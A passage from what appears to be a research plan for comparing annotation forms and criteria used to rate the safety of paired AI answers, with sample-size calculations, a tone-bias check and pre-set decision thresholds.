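|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Only one answer is safe | The safe one | The safe one | Safe and unsafe, the safe one wins |
| 20 | Both unsafe, one clearly worse | The less harmful one | Both bad | Both unsafe, the less harmful one wins |
| 20 | Both unsafe, about equal | No correct label | Both bad | Both unsafe, tie |
| 20 | Both safe, about equal | No correct label | Both good | Both safe, tie |
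| 20 | Experts still disagree after discussion | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |

Three experts should judge the pairs before they see either set of criteria. If the experts used the detailed criteria, annotators given those same criteria would agree with them more almost by definition. In each of the 40 equal pairs, the team adds a sentence of apology to one randomly chosen answer and changes nothing else.

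Each annotator judges 30 pairs in the same mix as the table. A week later they judge 20 of those again, ten in the original order and ten reversed. This takes 75 minutes per person at a minute and a half per pair.

The number of people depends on the difference the team wants to detect. Suppose 68% of votes match on repeat with the short definition, and the team wants to notice if detailed criteria raise this to 78% on the same form. For a 90% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the number of repeated pairs per group is

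n = 10.5 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

which gives 409. But one person's repeats resemble each other, because some people are steadier than others. If their results correlate at 0.1, a reasonable guess, the team must multiply by 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, which makes 1,186. Sixty people with 20 repeats each supply 1,200, so six groups need 360 people and about 450 hours of work, plus spare recruits for those who don't return. With half as many people, the pilot could reliably detect only a difference of about 14 points.

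### What to compare

Repeat agreement is a fair way to compare short and detailed criteria on the same form. It is less fair for comparing different forms, because extra buttons give people more ways to change their label. To compare forms, the team can instead count how often someone picks A one week and B the next, and also count the pairs on which that person picked a winner both times.

The team can best measure agreement with the experts on the 40 pairs with only one safe answer, because the correct winner is the same under all three forms. It should count how often raters pick the wrong winner separately from how often they pick none, since a guess under forced choice is right half the time. The team can then use the 40 pairs in which both answers are unsafe to measure how many of them raters catch with the four labels and with the two-step form.

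When annotators must choose between the answers in an equal pair, the share of votes for the apologetic answer shows whether they decide by tone. Each forced-choice group casts 600 of these votes, enough to detect a 60–40 split.

The team should also record how long each pair takes and how often each annotator presses each button. Zhao and colleagues found that the painting experts who called more ties agreed less with the group. All annotators in the test see the same mix of pairs, so large differences in how often they press "both bad" would suggest that they have different thresholds for calling a response bad.

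It is best to settle what would count as a win before the data arrive. These thresholds are examples.

| Design | Results that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | People pick the less harmful of two unequal unsafe answers at least 80% of the time, the apology wins close to half of the equal pairs, and the form is clearly faster |
| Four labels | People catch nearly as many double failures as with the two-step form, in less time, and use "both bad" at similar rates |
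| Two-step form | People catch at least 10 points more double failures, or usually also identify the less harmful answer, and rarely contradict their own verdicts |
| Detailed criteria | Repeat agreement and agreement with the experts both rise |
| Short definition | Detailed criteria improve neither by more than a few points |

If detailed criteria raise repeat agreement but not agreement with the experts, annotators are consistently applying a rule that the experts don't share. The team then has to find out whether the annotators misread the criteria or the experts disagree with the criteria.
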